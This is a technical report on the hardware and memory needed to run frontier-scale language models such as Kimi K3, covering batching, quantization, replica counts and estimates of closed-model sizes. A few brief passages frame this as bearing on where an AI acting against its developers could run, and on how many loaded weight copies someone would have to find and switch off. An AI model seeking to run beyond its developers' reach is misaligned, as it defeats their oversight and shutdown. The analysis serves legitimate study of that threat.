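# The hardware needed to run frontier-scale AI models, and its concentration in large data centers

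## What it means to run a large model

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Its behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. People usually call these numbers weights when they discuss storing them. Inference means using the finished model, which happens whenever a chatbot replies or an AI agent (a model that works through a task with software tools) takes its next step.

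The largest models have trillions of parameters and run on groups of specialized chips, mostly in data centers. Developers of the leading commercial models keep their weights private, so the best example is Kimi K3, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026. Its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers.

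### One request, step by step

When a user sends a question to a model, software first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, which for Kimi K3 has about 160,000 entries. The software then turns each token into a list of values and passes these lists through the model's layers in order. Each layer has two main parts: attention, which relates each token to the ones before it, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token separately. According to *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), these two parts together take up 94 to 96 percent of the running time.

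The first pass is called prefill. The whole prompt goes through the model's layers, and the program stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache, as *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) describes. The hardware can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are available from the start. At the end of the pass, the model scores every entry in its vocabulary, and the software picks the first token of the answer.

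In the next phase, decode, the model passes the new token through its layers to produce the following one, using the KV cache instead of reprocessing the earlier tokens. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes roughly 1,000 such passes, and ordinarily each must finish before the next can begin. Every pass also has to fetch weights and the KV cache from memory again, and *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) identifies this fetching as what limits the speed of decode.

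### The machines

Large models run on chips called accelerators. Most are GPUs, which were originally designed for graphics; Google's TPUs are another kind. Each accelerator is packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which normally holds the model's weights and working data. The chip also has a little memory next to its calculating units, but this is far too small to hold a large model, so data streams into it from HBM as needed. *PackInfer* (2026) describes this arrangement for the attention step.

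A node is one server, usually with eight accelerators. A rack is a cabinet of servers, and in the newest designs it can work almost as a single machine. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out this hardware, says fast links join the eight GPUs in each of its standard servers and all 72 GPUs in each Nvidia NVL72 rack. It also calls available GPU memory the primary technical constraint on running any large language model.

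### Capacity and bandwidth

Memory capacity, measured in gigabytes, determines whether a model fits, and memory bandwidth, measured in gigabytes or terabytes per second, determines how fast the chip can read the data stored there.

AMD's MI355X accelerator has 288 GB of HBM and reads 8 TB per second, according to the *SGLang AMD Cookbook*, a developer's guide. A hypothetical model with 200 GB of weights that uses every weight for every token would fit on one such chip. Each decode pass would have to read all 200 GB, which takes 25 milliseconds, so a single session could get at most 40 tokens a second, however many calculations the chip could do in that time. With memory of the same size but a tenth of the bandwidth, the model would still fit, but the limit would drop to 4 tokens a second. That is well below ordinary reading speed, which NVIDIA's *Demystifying AI Inference Deployments for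 Trillion Parameter Large Language Models* gives as 15 to 18 tokens a second. Extra memory capacity alone would not raise the limit, but splitting the weights across two chips would, provided the link between them is fast, because each chip would read its half at the same time.

Memory bandwidth is mostly not the limit on prefill. With a 5,000-token prompt, the chip can use each weight it fetches for many tokens, so its calculating units become the bottleneck. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that for Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, decode needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per calculation as prefill. However, it notes that newer models, which use a smaller share of their weights per token, are pushing prefill toward the memory limit too.

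Kimi K3, one of these newer models, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token. A pass for a single session therefore reads far less than the full set, but all the parameters still have to be in memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, reports a test in which the model gave a single user 118 tokens a second on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs.

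They then raised this to 370 with a technique that helps only because bandwidth is the limit. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and Kimi K3 checks all the predictions in one pass. When the predictions are good, fetching the weights once yields several tokens. Predictable text such as code gained about 4.7 tokens per pass, and creative writing gained about 2.6.

### Why operators process many sessions together

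A session is one conversation or one agent, with its own context. Decoding for a single session wastes most of an accelerator's computing capacity because the chip uses each weight only once per fetch, leaving the calculating units idle much of the time, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Operators therefore batch sessions, running many through the model in the same pass so that each fetch of the weights can be used for all of them.

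The gain is easy to work out. Let W be the size of the weights, C the size of one session's KV cache, B the number of sessions in the batch and M the memory bandwidth. If reading memory is the only bottleneck, then

time per pass = (W + B × C) / M

total tokens per second = B × M / (W + B × C)

If each session on the imaginary 200 GB model has a 1 GB cache, a chip serving one session reads 201 GB per pass and produces about 40 tokens a second. With fifty sessions, it reads 250 GB per pass, which takes 31 milliseconds. Each session then gets 32 tokens a second, a fifth fewer than before, but the chip produces 1,600 in total, forty times as many.

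The gain tapers off as the batch grows. Sessions share the weights, but each has its own cache, and the chip must read every cache on every pass. The caches also take up memory, and 88 sessions would fill the chip's 288 GB. In a large enough batch, the feed-forward calculations can also use up the chip's computing power, a limit not included in the formula.

Measurements on real hardware show the same trade-off. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, publishes benchmarks of Kimi K3's one-trillion-parameter predecessors on an Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack. When each user received 141 tokens a second, each chip produced 733 tokens a second at a cost of $0.70 per million tokens. When each user received 103, each chip produced 1,545, at $0.33 per million. In a third configuration, with about 1,200 requests in progress at once, each chip produced close to 9,000 tokens a second, at less than six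 cents per million. Someone who runs a single agent on such a machine still has to load all the weights, and nearly all of the capacity they pay for goes unused.

Serving software constantly changes the batch, adding new requests and dropping finished ones while the others continue. It also splits long prompts into chunks so that one user's document does not delay everyone else's answers. Large operators may also run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, since the two phases strain different parts of the hardware. The prefill chips then send the KV cache over the network to the decode chips.

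### Replicas and sessions

A replica is one complete set of a model's weights, loaded and ready to serve. In the example above, one replica serves fifty agents, each with its own session. A fifty-first agent would need another gigabyte of memory, whereas a second replica would need another 200 gigabytes.

A replica can occupy part of a node or span several. In AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark*, one eight-GPU node hosts two independent replicas of a one-trillion-parameter model, on four GPUs each. The cloud company Lambda spreads one replica of Kimi K3 over 16 GPUs in two nodes. When prefill and decode run on separate hardware, each needs its own copy of the weights. One of the set-ups that NVIDIA documents for Kimi K3 uses eight GPUs for prefill and eight for decode, so a single session passes through two replicas.

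Discussions of "AI copies" often confuse the number of sessions with the number of replicas. For example, the 2024 post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* assumes that one Nvidia H100 GPU can run a 70-billion-parameter model at 2,000 tokens a second and that one instance needs 40. On those assumptions, the cluster of about 24,000 GPUs on which Meta trained one such model, Llama 3 70B, could run 1.2 million "concurrent instances". These are sessions, spread across 24,000 replicas, with one replica per GPU and fifty sessions on each. The session count measures how much work the cluster could do at once, but it is fifty times the number of loaded sets of weights that someone would have to find and switch off.

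Philosophers who want to count digital minds face a similar choice of unit. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) observes that one model on one GPU cluster might hold the conversations of a hundred virtual friends, and it counts the friends. Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation, a unit close to a session. Shiller's earlier paper, *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (2025), left open whether a cluster that interweaves many replies could contain many minds or at most one. The choice of unit doesn't change the hardware required, which depends on how many replicas are loaded and how much cache their sessions need.

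### Minimum and production footprint

There are two ways to count the chips one replica needs. The minimum footprint is the least hardware that can load a replica and run it at a usable speed. The production footprint is the larger group of accelerators that can serve it to many users economically.

Running a large model efficiently can take many more GPUs than storing it. The example model in NVIDIA's post on trillion-parameter models has 1.8 trillion parameters at half a byte each, which fit on five GPUs with 192 GB of memory apiece. With 64 GPUs available, however, the arrangement with the highest output at reading speed spread a single copy of the model across all 64.

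According to vLLM's developers, Kimi K3 needs at least eight Nvidia B300s, eight AMD MI355Xs, or sixteen of Nvidia's slightly older B200s. Even the eight-GPU B300 server is a tight fit. AMD says the weights take up about 205 GB of each chip's memory on eight MI355Xs, which leaves about 83 GB per chip for sessions and everything else. Hyperstack, another cloud company, ran the model on 32 H100s, which are older still and not on vLLM's list. The four nodes cost $64 an hour, and the model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. At 32 GPUs per replica, the 24,000 GPUs in the Llama example would hold 750 replicas of Kimi K3 if they were all H100s.

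vLLM's deployment guide, *Kimi K3*, lists a minimum of eight GB300s but calls for several nodes to handle production traffic. In the launch announcement on its Kimi site, Moonshot AI recommends groups of 64 or more accelerators, at least eight times the minimum, saying that inference becomes more efficient when more chips share fast links. The production figure is for a business that needs to serve customers cheaply. An operator who needs only a few sessions and can accept a high cost per token can use the minimum.

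Training a model takes much more hardware than running it. Besides the weights, the accelerators must hold gradients, which show how to change each weight, and optimizer states, which are running averages that keep those changes steady. CoreWeave estimates that fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, can need three to four times the GPU memory of inference. The difference in the number of chips is far greater, as the comparison between Meta's 24,000 GPUs and a single H100 suggests. All the chips in a training run are changing the same weights, so they have to keep exchanging results. Replicas that serve users don't need to communicate with each other, so an operator can add them one at a time and in different buildings.

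A model can run on a tiny fraction of the hardware that trained it, but a model like Kimi K3 still needs at least a full server of recent accelerators. If capable models need large, specialized machines, does that limit where an AI acting against its developers could run?

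## Memory needed to hold the weights

How large and specialized the machine has to be depends first on how much memory the weights fill. The basic calculation is one multiplication:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Real models complicate it in two ways. Compact number formats need scale factors, which are extra numbers that sit alongside the weights, and most models keep some of their parts in a more precise format than the rest. The full calculation therefore goes part by part:

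memory for weights = sum over all parts of (parameters × bits per parameter / 8) + scale factors

### Number formats

BF16, long the usual format for weights, uses 16 bits, or two bytes, for each number. Quantization means storing the numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory to about a quarter, but 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, and a large model's weights vary too much in size for one set of 16 values to suit them all.

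Compact formats get around this by dividing the weights into groups and giving each group its own scale factor. In MXFP4, the format Kimi K3 uses, each group has 32 weights and one 8-bit scale factor. *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4*, the model card for a converted version of an earlier Kimi model, describes this layout. Each weight is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, times the scale factor. If the scale factor is 1/64, a weight of 0.04 is rounded to 3/64, or about 0.047. INT4 works similarly but with evenly spaced values.

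| Format | Bits per weight | Scale factors | Bytes per parameter | 2.78 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | none | 2 | 5.56 TB |
| FP8 | 8 | few, often one per large block | about 1 | 2.78 TB |
| INT4 | 4 | one per group, size varies | 0.5 plus scales | 1.39 TB plus scales |
| MXFP4 | 4 | 8 bits per 32 weights | 0.53 | 1.48 TB |

A model can tolerate an error of 17 percent in a single weight because it adds up thousands of products at every step, and many of the errors cancel out. Training can also compensate for these errors. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with 4-bit rounding from the start of fine-tuning, so the model learned its final behavior with the rounded weights.

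Converting a finished model to lower precision without further training slightly reduces its accuracy. The converted version of Kimi K2.6 scored 89.05 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 89.62 percent for the official version. Both versions have 4-bit weights, but the official one keeps its intermediate results at 16 bits, while the converted one rounds them to 4 bits. MMLU is a weak test of how well a model performs long agent tasks, where small errors have more time to build up.

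### Kimi K3, part by part

At half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.78 trillion parameters would take up 1.39 TB, but the actual files take up 1.56 TB. AMD added up the storage for each part of the model, covering all 497,220 tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the files. The parameter counts below are calculated from AMD's sizes and the number formats.

| Part of the model | Format | Parameters | Size |
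|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts (blocks of which each token uses only a few) | MXFP4 | 2,722.7 billion | 1,446.5 GB |
| Attention | BF16 | 36.2 billion | 72.4 GB |
| Shared experts (blocks that every token uses) | BF16 | 12.2 billion | 24.3 GB |
| Everything else, including vocabulary and image input | BF16 | 8.9 billion | 17.7 GB |
| Total | | 2,780 billion | 1,560.9 GB |

The real size exceeds the estimate by 171 GB, for two reasons that contribute almost equally. The routed experts have one scale factor for every 32 weights, or about 85 billion scale factors of one byte each, which adds 85 GB. The other parts hold only about 57 billion parameters, but these are stored at two bytes each and take up 114 GB instead of 29, which adds another 86 GB.

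SemiAnalysis lists the dimensions in the model's configuration file, and these can be used to check the largest row. Kimi K3 has 92 layers with 896 routed experts each, and every expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers. That makes 2.7227 trillion parameters. At 4.25 bits each, they need 1,446.456 GB, which matches AMD's figure exactly.

Quantizing the remaining parts too would have saved Moonshot only about 84 GB, or 5 percent of the total. Every token passes through nearly all of these parts, so rounding errors in them would affect all of the model's output.

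Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) reports that the cloud company's download takes up 1,560.94 GB on disk. This is only about 76 MB more than the total above, roughly the size expected for the headers that list half a million tensors.

### From terabytes to chips

Holding the 1,561 GB of weights takes at least six accelerators with 288 GB of memory each, such as AMD's MI355X or Nvidia's B300. In practice, operators use eight.

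The weights don't divide evenly among the eight chips because AMD's software keeps full copies of some smaller parts on every chip. Each chip therefore holds 205 GB rather than the 195 GB of an even split. AMD calculates that one session with a million tokens of context adds about 15 GB per chip, and further sessions and working buffers need more memory.

Eight of Nvidia's B200s, with 192 GB each, have 1,536 GB in total. That is 25 GB less than the weights need, even if they are split perfectly and no sessions are running. With AMD's way of dividing the model, each chip would be 13 GB over its limit. An operator could also quantize the remaining 16-bit parts, which would reduce the weights to about 1,477 GB. That would leave about 7 GB per chip for everything else, which is probably too little to be of much use.

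Kimi K3 needs at least 16 B200s, even though nine would have enough memory, because of how the model is split across chips. The usual method, tensor parallelism, cuts every large matrix into equal slices, one per chip. Kimi K3's attention has 96 parallel units, called heads, and its layers pass along lists of 7,168 values. Hyperstack explains that the number of chips has to divide both numbers evenly, so the only possible sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

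This rule requires extra chips on older hardware. Twenty H100s, with 80 GB each, would have enough memory for the weights, but 16 don't, and the next permitted size is 32. On Hyperstack's cluster of 32, the weights took up 59.6 of the 78.2 GB available on each card. An operator can work around the rule by giving different layers to different groups of chips. vLLM's deployment guide, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, includes a layout for 16 chips that splits the layers between two groups of eight. A similar arrangement might fit the model on 24 H100s, though neither guide describes one.

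| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Chips by simple division | Chips in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 (Hyperstack) |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 (by the divisibility rule) |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 16 (vLLM) |
| Nvidia B300, AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 6 | 8 (vLLM) |

H100s can hold 4-bit weights even though they have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. The software on Hyperstack's cluster expands each block of weights to 16 bits during the multiplication and then discards the expanded version. This takes extra time but no extra memory, so an older chip needs no more space for the weights than a new one.

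These counts are for the minimum footprint and assume that all the weights are in HBM. An operator who can tolerate slower memory needs fewer accelerators. Moonshot recommends 64 or more.

### How models and chips have grown

Kimi K3's predecessor was about a third of its size. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. A later version, Kimi K2 Thinking, stores its weights in INT4, so they take up at least 0.5 TB. The *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* gives eight H200s as the smallest practical group for running it with long contexts. Four H200s have a total of 564 GB, which would leave almost no memory free after loading the weights, their scale factors and the higher-precision parts.

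The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which falls between the two Kimi models in size, in April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro inference benchmarks* lists 1.6 trillion parameters, with the experts in a 4-bit format and most of the rest in FP8. The expert dimensions on that page imply that the experts contain about 1.55 trillion parameters. If their scale factors take as much space as in MXFP4, the whole model needs roughly 0.9 TB, so it would fit on eight H200s, five B200s or four MI355Xs, before counting the memory needed for sessions. The version DeepSeek released in August has a draft model attached and is listed at 1.7 trillion parameters.

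When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it called the model the world's largest open-weight system, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. The same report said that MiniMax, another Chinese company, was working on a slightly smaller model with 2.7 trillion parameters. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in late October that the French company Mistral had released a smaller model, about as large as Kimi K2.

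The largest open-weight models grew almost threefold in a year, but holding their weights still took at least eight of the most suitable accelerators, because memory per chip grew as well. An eight-chip server has 640 GB of accelerator memory with H100s, 1,128 GB with H200s, 1,536 GB with B200s and 2,304 GB with B300s.

Smaller number formats have contributed about as much as larger memories to the number of parameters a set of chips can hold. Eight H100s can hold at most 320 billion parameters in BF16, whereas eight B300s can hold about 4.3 trillion in MXFP4. Of this roughly 14-fold increase, a factor of 3.6 comes from the chips and a factor of almost 3.8 from the format. The gain from the format will be hard to repeat, because going from 4 bits to 2 would at most halve the memory needed and would leave only four possible values per weight. If models keep growing at the recent pace, the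 number of chips per replica will depend mostly on how fast memory per chip grows.

### Estimating closed models from price and speed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders have to infer them, for example from how fast a model answers and how much its developer charges.

Decoding speed depends on how many bytes the chips have to read for each token, so it helps an outsider estimate a model's size. Suppose a service gives a user 100 tokens per second, and an outsider guesses that the model runs on eight chips that each read 8 TB per second. Together the chips read 64 TB per second, or at most 640 GB per token, which is enough for 640 billion parameters in FP8 or about 1.2 trillion in MXFP4. If the service actually uses 16 chips, both figures double.

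In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more, because outsiders do not know the hardware, batch size, number format or serving software. The example of Kimi K3 suggests that the error can be larger. A draft model tripled Kimi K3's speed without changing its size, so an outsider who worked from the higher speed without allowing for drafting would have set the limit at a third of the right value.

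Prices are no better as evidence. In the tests of Kimi K3's predecessors described earlier, the cost per token on the same rack varied more than tenfold depending on how the operator ran it, and prices also include the developer's profit margin.

A closed model's memory needs are hard to estimate from its speed, because speed mainly reflects the parameters the model uses for each token (its active parameters), while the chips have to hold all of them. Kimi K3 has 27 times as many total parameters as active ones, Kimi K2 has 31 times as many, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 33 times as many. Someone who estimates a closed model's active parameters from its speed could multiply by 30 to estimate the total, but cannot know whether that model has a similar ratio.

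### Estimating closed models from obscure facts

Li's own method measures how much a model knows rather than how fast it runs. A model must have stored an obscure fact, such as the year a minor museum opened, because it can't work it out like the answer to a math problem. Earlier research that Li cites found that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that can recall more of these facts must have more parameters.

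Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, with help from a language model for the easier ones. Many ask when an institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for their research field and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author. Li set the levels using six reference models of increasing size. For example, a question belongs to the third level if the third model answers it and the second does not. Li then removed 89 questions that were ambiguous or had errors.

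To connect scores with sizes, Li tested 93 open-weight models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

score = a × log₁₀(parameters) + b

Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score. Size accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). Li uses the fitted line to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

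Li also checked the method by leaving out one open model at a time and predicting its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 72 percent of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90 percent interval is wider, about a factor of 3.2 either way. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, but the memory they need depends on the total number. In these models, the scores follow the total number of parameters more closely than the active number (R² of 0.67 against 0.41).

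The table gives Li's estimates for some leading models. The last column shows how many 288 GB chips would be needed to hold the weights alone. The low figure is based on the bottom of Li's interval with weights stored in MXFP4, and the high figure is based on the top with weights stored in FP8.

| Model | Central estimate | 90 percent interval | 288 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 5.3 trillion | 1.7 to 17.1 trillion | 4 to 60 |
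| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion | 3 to 53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion | 3 to 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion | 2 to 34 |
| Grok-4 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion | 2 to 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion | 1 to 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion | 1 to 3 |

The estimate in the last row is almost certainly too low. Li's scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, and Anthropic's newer models often decline to answer when they aren't sure. A difference of five percentage points is enough to double or halve an estimate. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which, taken literally, would make it more than 20 times smaller. But Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the questions at the fifth level of difficulty, while 3.7 Sonnet refused only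 15 percent. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

The estimates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, at the top of the table, are uncertain for a different reason. Li had hardly any open models above 1 trillion parameters to calibrate with, and none above 1.6 trillion, so these estimates come from extending the line beyond the data. Kimi K3 would be a useful test, but it is not among the 93 models. The table also does not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.6 or its successors.

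The method has also needed a serious correction. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters, twice the present figure. Two critics, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the code did not score answers as the paper described, and that the estimates for the largest models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li dropped the penalty in response. This choice barely affects the fit to the open models but can change estimates for closed models by a factor of two or three, so a good fit is weaker evidence that those estimates are accurate than it might seem.

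In the comments on the critics' post, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, one reader expected the method to underestimate the size of future models, because developers may stop putting training effort into very obscure facts. Another wondered whether it might overestimate the size of small models that learned from the answers of larger ones. Someone replied that learning from a large model doesn't give a small model more room for facts. That seems right, but nobody in the exchange had tested it.

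*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses famous texts instead of obscure facts. It measures how accurately models reproduce passages of different lengths and relates the results to size, again using open-weight models as the reference. The method gives only lower bounds. For some developers these bounds rise steeply from one generation to the next, while others seem to keep their models under a fixed size.

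Kimi K3 provides another rough check on the size of closed models. NDTV reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found its performance comparable to that of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are therefore enough for roughly that level of ability, and a closed model would not need to be much larger to reach it.

On Li's central estimate, GPT-5.5's weights would take up 2.5 TB in MXFP4, slightly more than a server with eight B300s can hold. In FP8 they would take up 4.7 TB, slightly more than two such servers can hold. Even a model with 17.1 trillion parameters in FP8, the most demanding case in the table, would fit in a single rack of 72 chips with 288 GB each, which has 20.7 TB in total. In BF16 the same model would need two racks.

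## Why mixture-of-experts models still need all their memory

The chip counts above are based on keeping every parameter in accelerator memory. Kimi K3 uses fewer than 4 percent of its parameters for any one token, whereas a dense model uses all of them, because Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. In 92 of its 93 layers, it has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one large one, and each token passes through only a few of them.

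### How a token reaches its experts

*GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation inside a mixture-of-experts layer. A token arrives from the attention step as a list of 7,168 values.

1. A small matrix, the router, turns the list into 896 scores, one per expert, and squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1.
2. The software adds a fixed correction to each expert's score and picks the 16 experts with the highest results.
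3. It divides the 16 uncorrected scores by their sum, which gives 16 weightings that add up to 1.
4. Another matrix shortens the token's list to 3,584 values. Each of the 16 experts processes this shorter list and returns one of the same length.
5. The layer multiplies each expert's list by its weighting, adds up the results, rescales the sum and expands it back to 7,168 values.
6. Finally, it adds the output of two shared experts, which process every token at full width.

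The next layer has its own router and its own 896 experts, so a token goes through 92 separate selections.

The correction in step 2 spreads the work among the experts, because training otherwise tends to favor a few and neglect the others. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that DeepSeek's V3 model adjusted the balance in steps of a fixed size, while Kimi K3's method follows the distribution of the load and reacts faster. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the first few layers of DeepSeek's newer model use a fixed formula instead of learned scores, assigning experts by the token's number in the vocabulary.

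### Total and active parameters

Kimi K3's routed experts hold 2.72 trillion parameters, or 98 percent of the total. A single token uses only 16 of the 896 experts in each layer, which comes to

92 layers × 16 experts × 3 matrices × 3,584 × 3,072 = 48.6 billion parameters.

Every token also passes through the attention parts (36.2 billion parameters), the shared experts (12.2 billion) and about 7.3 billion of the remaining parameters. Together with the routed experts selected for that token, these make up 104 billion active parameters, the number on Kimi's model card; AMD puts it at about 103 billion. The routed experts therefore fill nearly all of the memory but account for less than half of the parameters used on any one token.

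Each active parameter requires about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. A token therefore takes about 0.2 trillion operations, compared with 5.6 trillion for a dense model of the same size. Neither figure includes the work of comparing the token with earlier ones, which grows with context length.

Developers accept the extra memory because the saving also applies to training. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that recent MoE models cost roughly a tenth as much to train as dense models of equal quality.

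The shortened list in step 4 halves the size of each expert. *LatentMoE* (2026), which describes this type of layer, uses the saving to add more experts and send each token to more of them, rather than to reduce total memory.

### Why the idle experts must stay loaded

An operator cannot know in advance which experts a token will need. Each router works on the output of the previous layer, so it selects the experts only just before they have to run. At the 118 tokens a second that vLLM's developers measured for a single user, Kimi K3 finishes a layer in less than a tenth of a millisecond. The experts for one token total 25.8 GB across all layers, and the next token may need a different set. Fetching them from outside the accelerators for every token is possible but much slower.

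How quickly the idle experts come into use follows from a short calculation. Suppose each token picks k of E experts, with every expert equally likely and no connection between one token's choice and another's. The chance that a token skips a particular expert is 1 − k/E, and the chance that B tokens all skip it is (1 − k/E)^B. The expected number of experts in use is therefore

E × (1 − (1 − k/E)^B)

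*MoESD* (2025) derives this number and compares it with measured counts. B can count successive tokens in one session as well as tokens in a batch. By this formula, a Kimi K3 session would use nearly all 896 experts in every layer within 500 tokens. In practice it would take longer, because the tokens in one conversation resemble each other.

The table applies the formula to batches in which each session produces one token per pass. The last two columns add the 111 GB of other weights that every pass reads.

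| Sessions in the batch | Experts used per layer | Share of experts | Weights read per pass | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2% | 137 GB | 137 GB |
| 16 | 224 | 25% | 474 GB | 30 GB |
| 64 | 613 | 68% | 1,101 GB | 17 GB |
| 256 | 887 | 99% | 1,543 GB | 6 GB |
| 1,024 | 896 | 100% | 1,558 GB | 1.5 GB |

With a single session, most of the data read from memory is for attention and the other parts that every token uses, because their weights are stored at 16 bits. Each pass reads nearly the whole model when there are 256 sessions.

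Batching therefore helps an MoE model less at first than it helps a dense model. In the earlier formula for the speed of a batch, W, the size of the weights, was fixed, but an MoE model has to read more of W in each pass as the batch grows. Going from 1 session to 256 makes each pass read 11 times as much, so each user's answer slows down accordingly, although total output still rises more than twentyfold.

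### Uneven routing and duplicate experts

In practice, routers don't distribute tokens evenly among experts. In *CRAFT*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran documents through two large MoE models and counted the tokens each expert received. In one layer of DeepSeek-R1, the busiest expert had more than 27 times the average load. Each token in that model uses 8 of 256 experts, so this expert received roughly five out of six tokens. In a more balanced layer, the busiest expert had about 2.5 times the average load.

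Some experts are chosen more often than others, so a batch uses fewer different experts than the formula predicts. The effect can be small even when the routing is very uneven. In the lopsided DeepSeek layer, the top two experts handled about 20 percent of the load. If the others shared the rest evenly, a batch of 64 would use 81 percent of the experts, compared with 87 percent under even routing.

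In measurements on other models, batches also read a large share of the experts. *SlimWise* (2026) found that a batch of 64 read about 75 percent of a 60 GiB pool of experts, and that the largest batch tested read nearly all of it. In *XShare* (2026), a batch of 32 read 62 percent of the experts and a batch of 64 read 95 percent.

Software can reduce the number of experts a batch uses by sending tokens to experts that other tokens in the batch already need. With 16 tokens per batch, *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) cut the delay in the expert layers by 39 percent on a 30-billion-parameter model and by 15 percent on a 235-billion-parameter model. This reduces the time spent reading experts from memory, but all of them must still be stored there because the next batch may need different ones.

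Popular experts cause more trouble when an operator places different experts on different chips, because all the chips must wait for the busiest one. Putting popular and unpopular experts on the same chip helps, unless a single expert gets more work than a chip's fair share. In that case, operators store duplicates of the popular experts and divide the tokens among the copies.

EPLB, a widely used balancing program, adds at least one duplicate expert per layer on every chip. For Kimi K3 on 64 chips, this would take 1.6 GB per chip, or 103 GB in total, adding about 7 percent to the memory the experts already need. Much of that extra memory would be wasted, because Zhao and colleagues found hardly any benefit beyond 16 duplicates per layer, and some layers needed almost none. Their own program assigns duplicates layer by layer and raised output by an average of 14 percent over EPLB.

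An operator with one eight-chip server can avoid duplicating popular experts by using tensor parallelism, which splits each expert across all eight chips so that a popular expert adds the same work to each chip.

### Removing and merging experts

Researchers have tried to save memory by deleting experts, which is called pruning, or by merging several into one. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) runs sample text through a model and scores each expert by how much it adds to the output when the router picks it. The score is the expert's weighting multiplied by the size of its output, averaged over the tokens it processed. The method then deletes the lowest scorers without retraining the model. An expert that is rarely needed can therefore survive if it adds a lot to the output when it is picked.

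They tested this method, REAP, on Kimi K2, which has 384 routed experts per layer. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Full model | 25% of experts removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 55.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Using tools, overall | 66.6 | 63.5 | 56.4 |
| Using tools over several turns | 35.5 | 26.3 | 16.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |

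Coding ability remained after half the experts were removed, but the score for using tools over several turns fell by more than half. The small gains on bug fixing may be noise, since the larger models had only one run each. The choice of which experts to remove matters a great deal. When Lasby and colleagues instead deleted the least frequently used quarter, the bug-fixing score dropped to zero.

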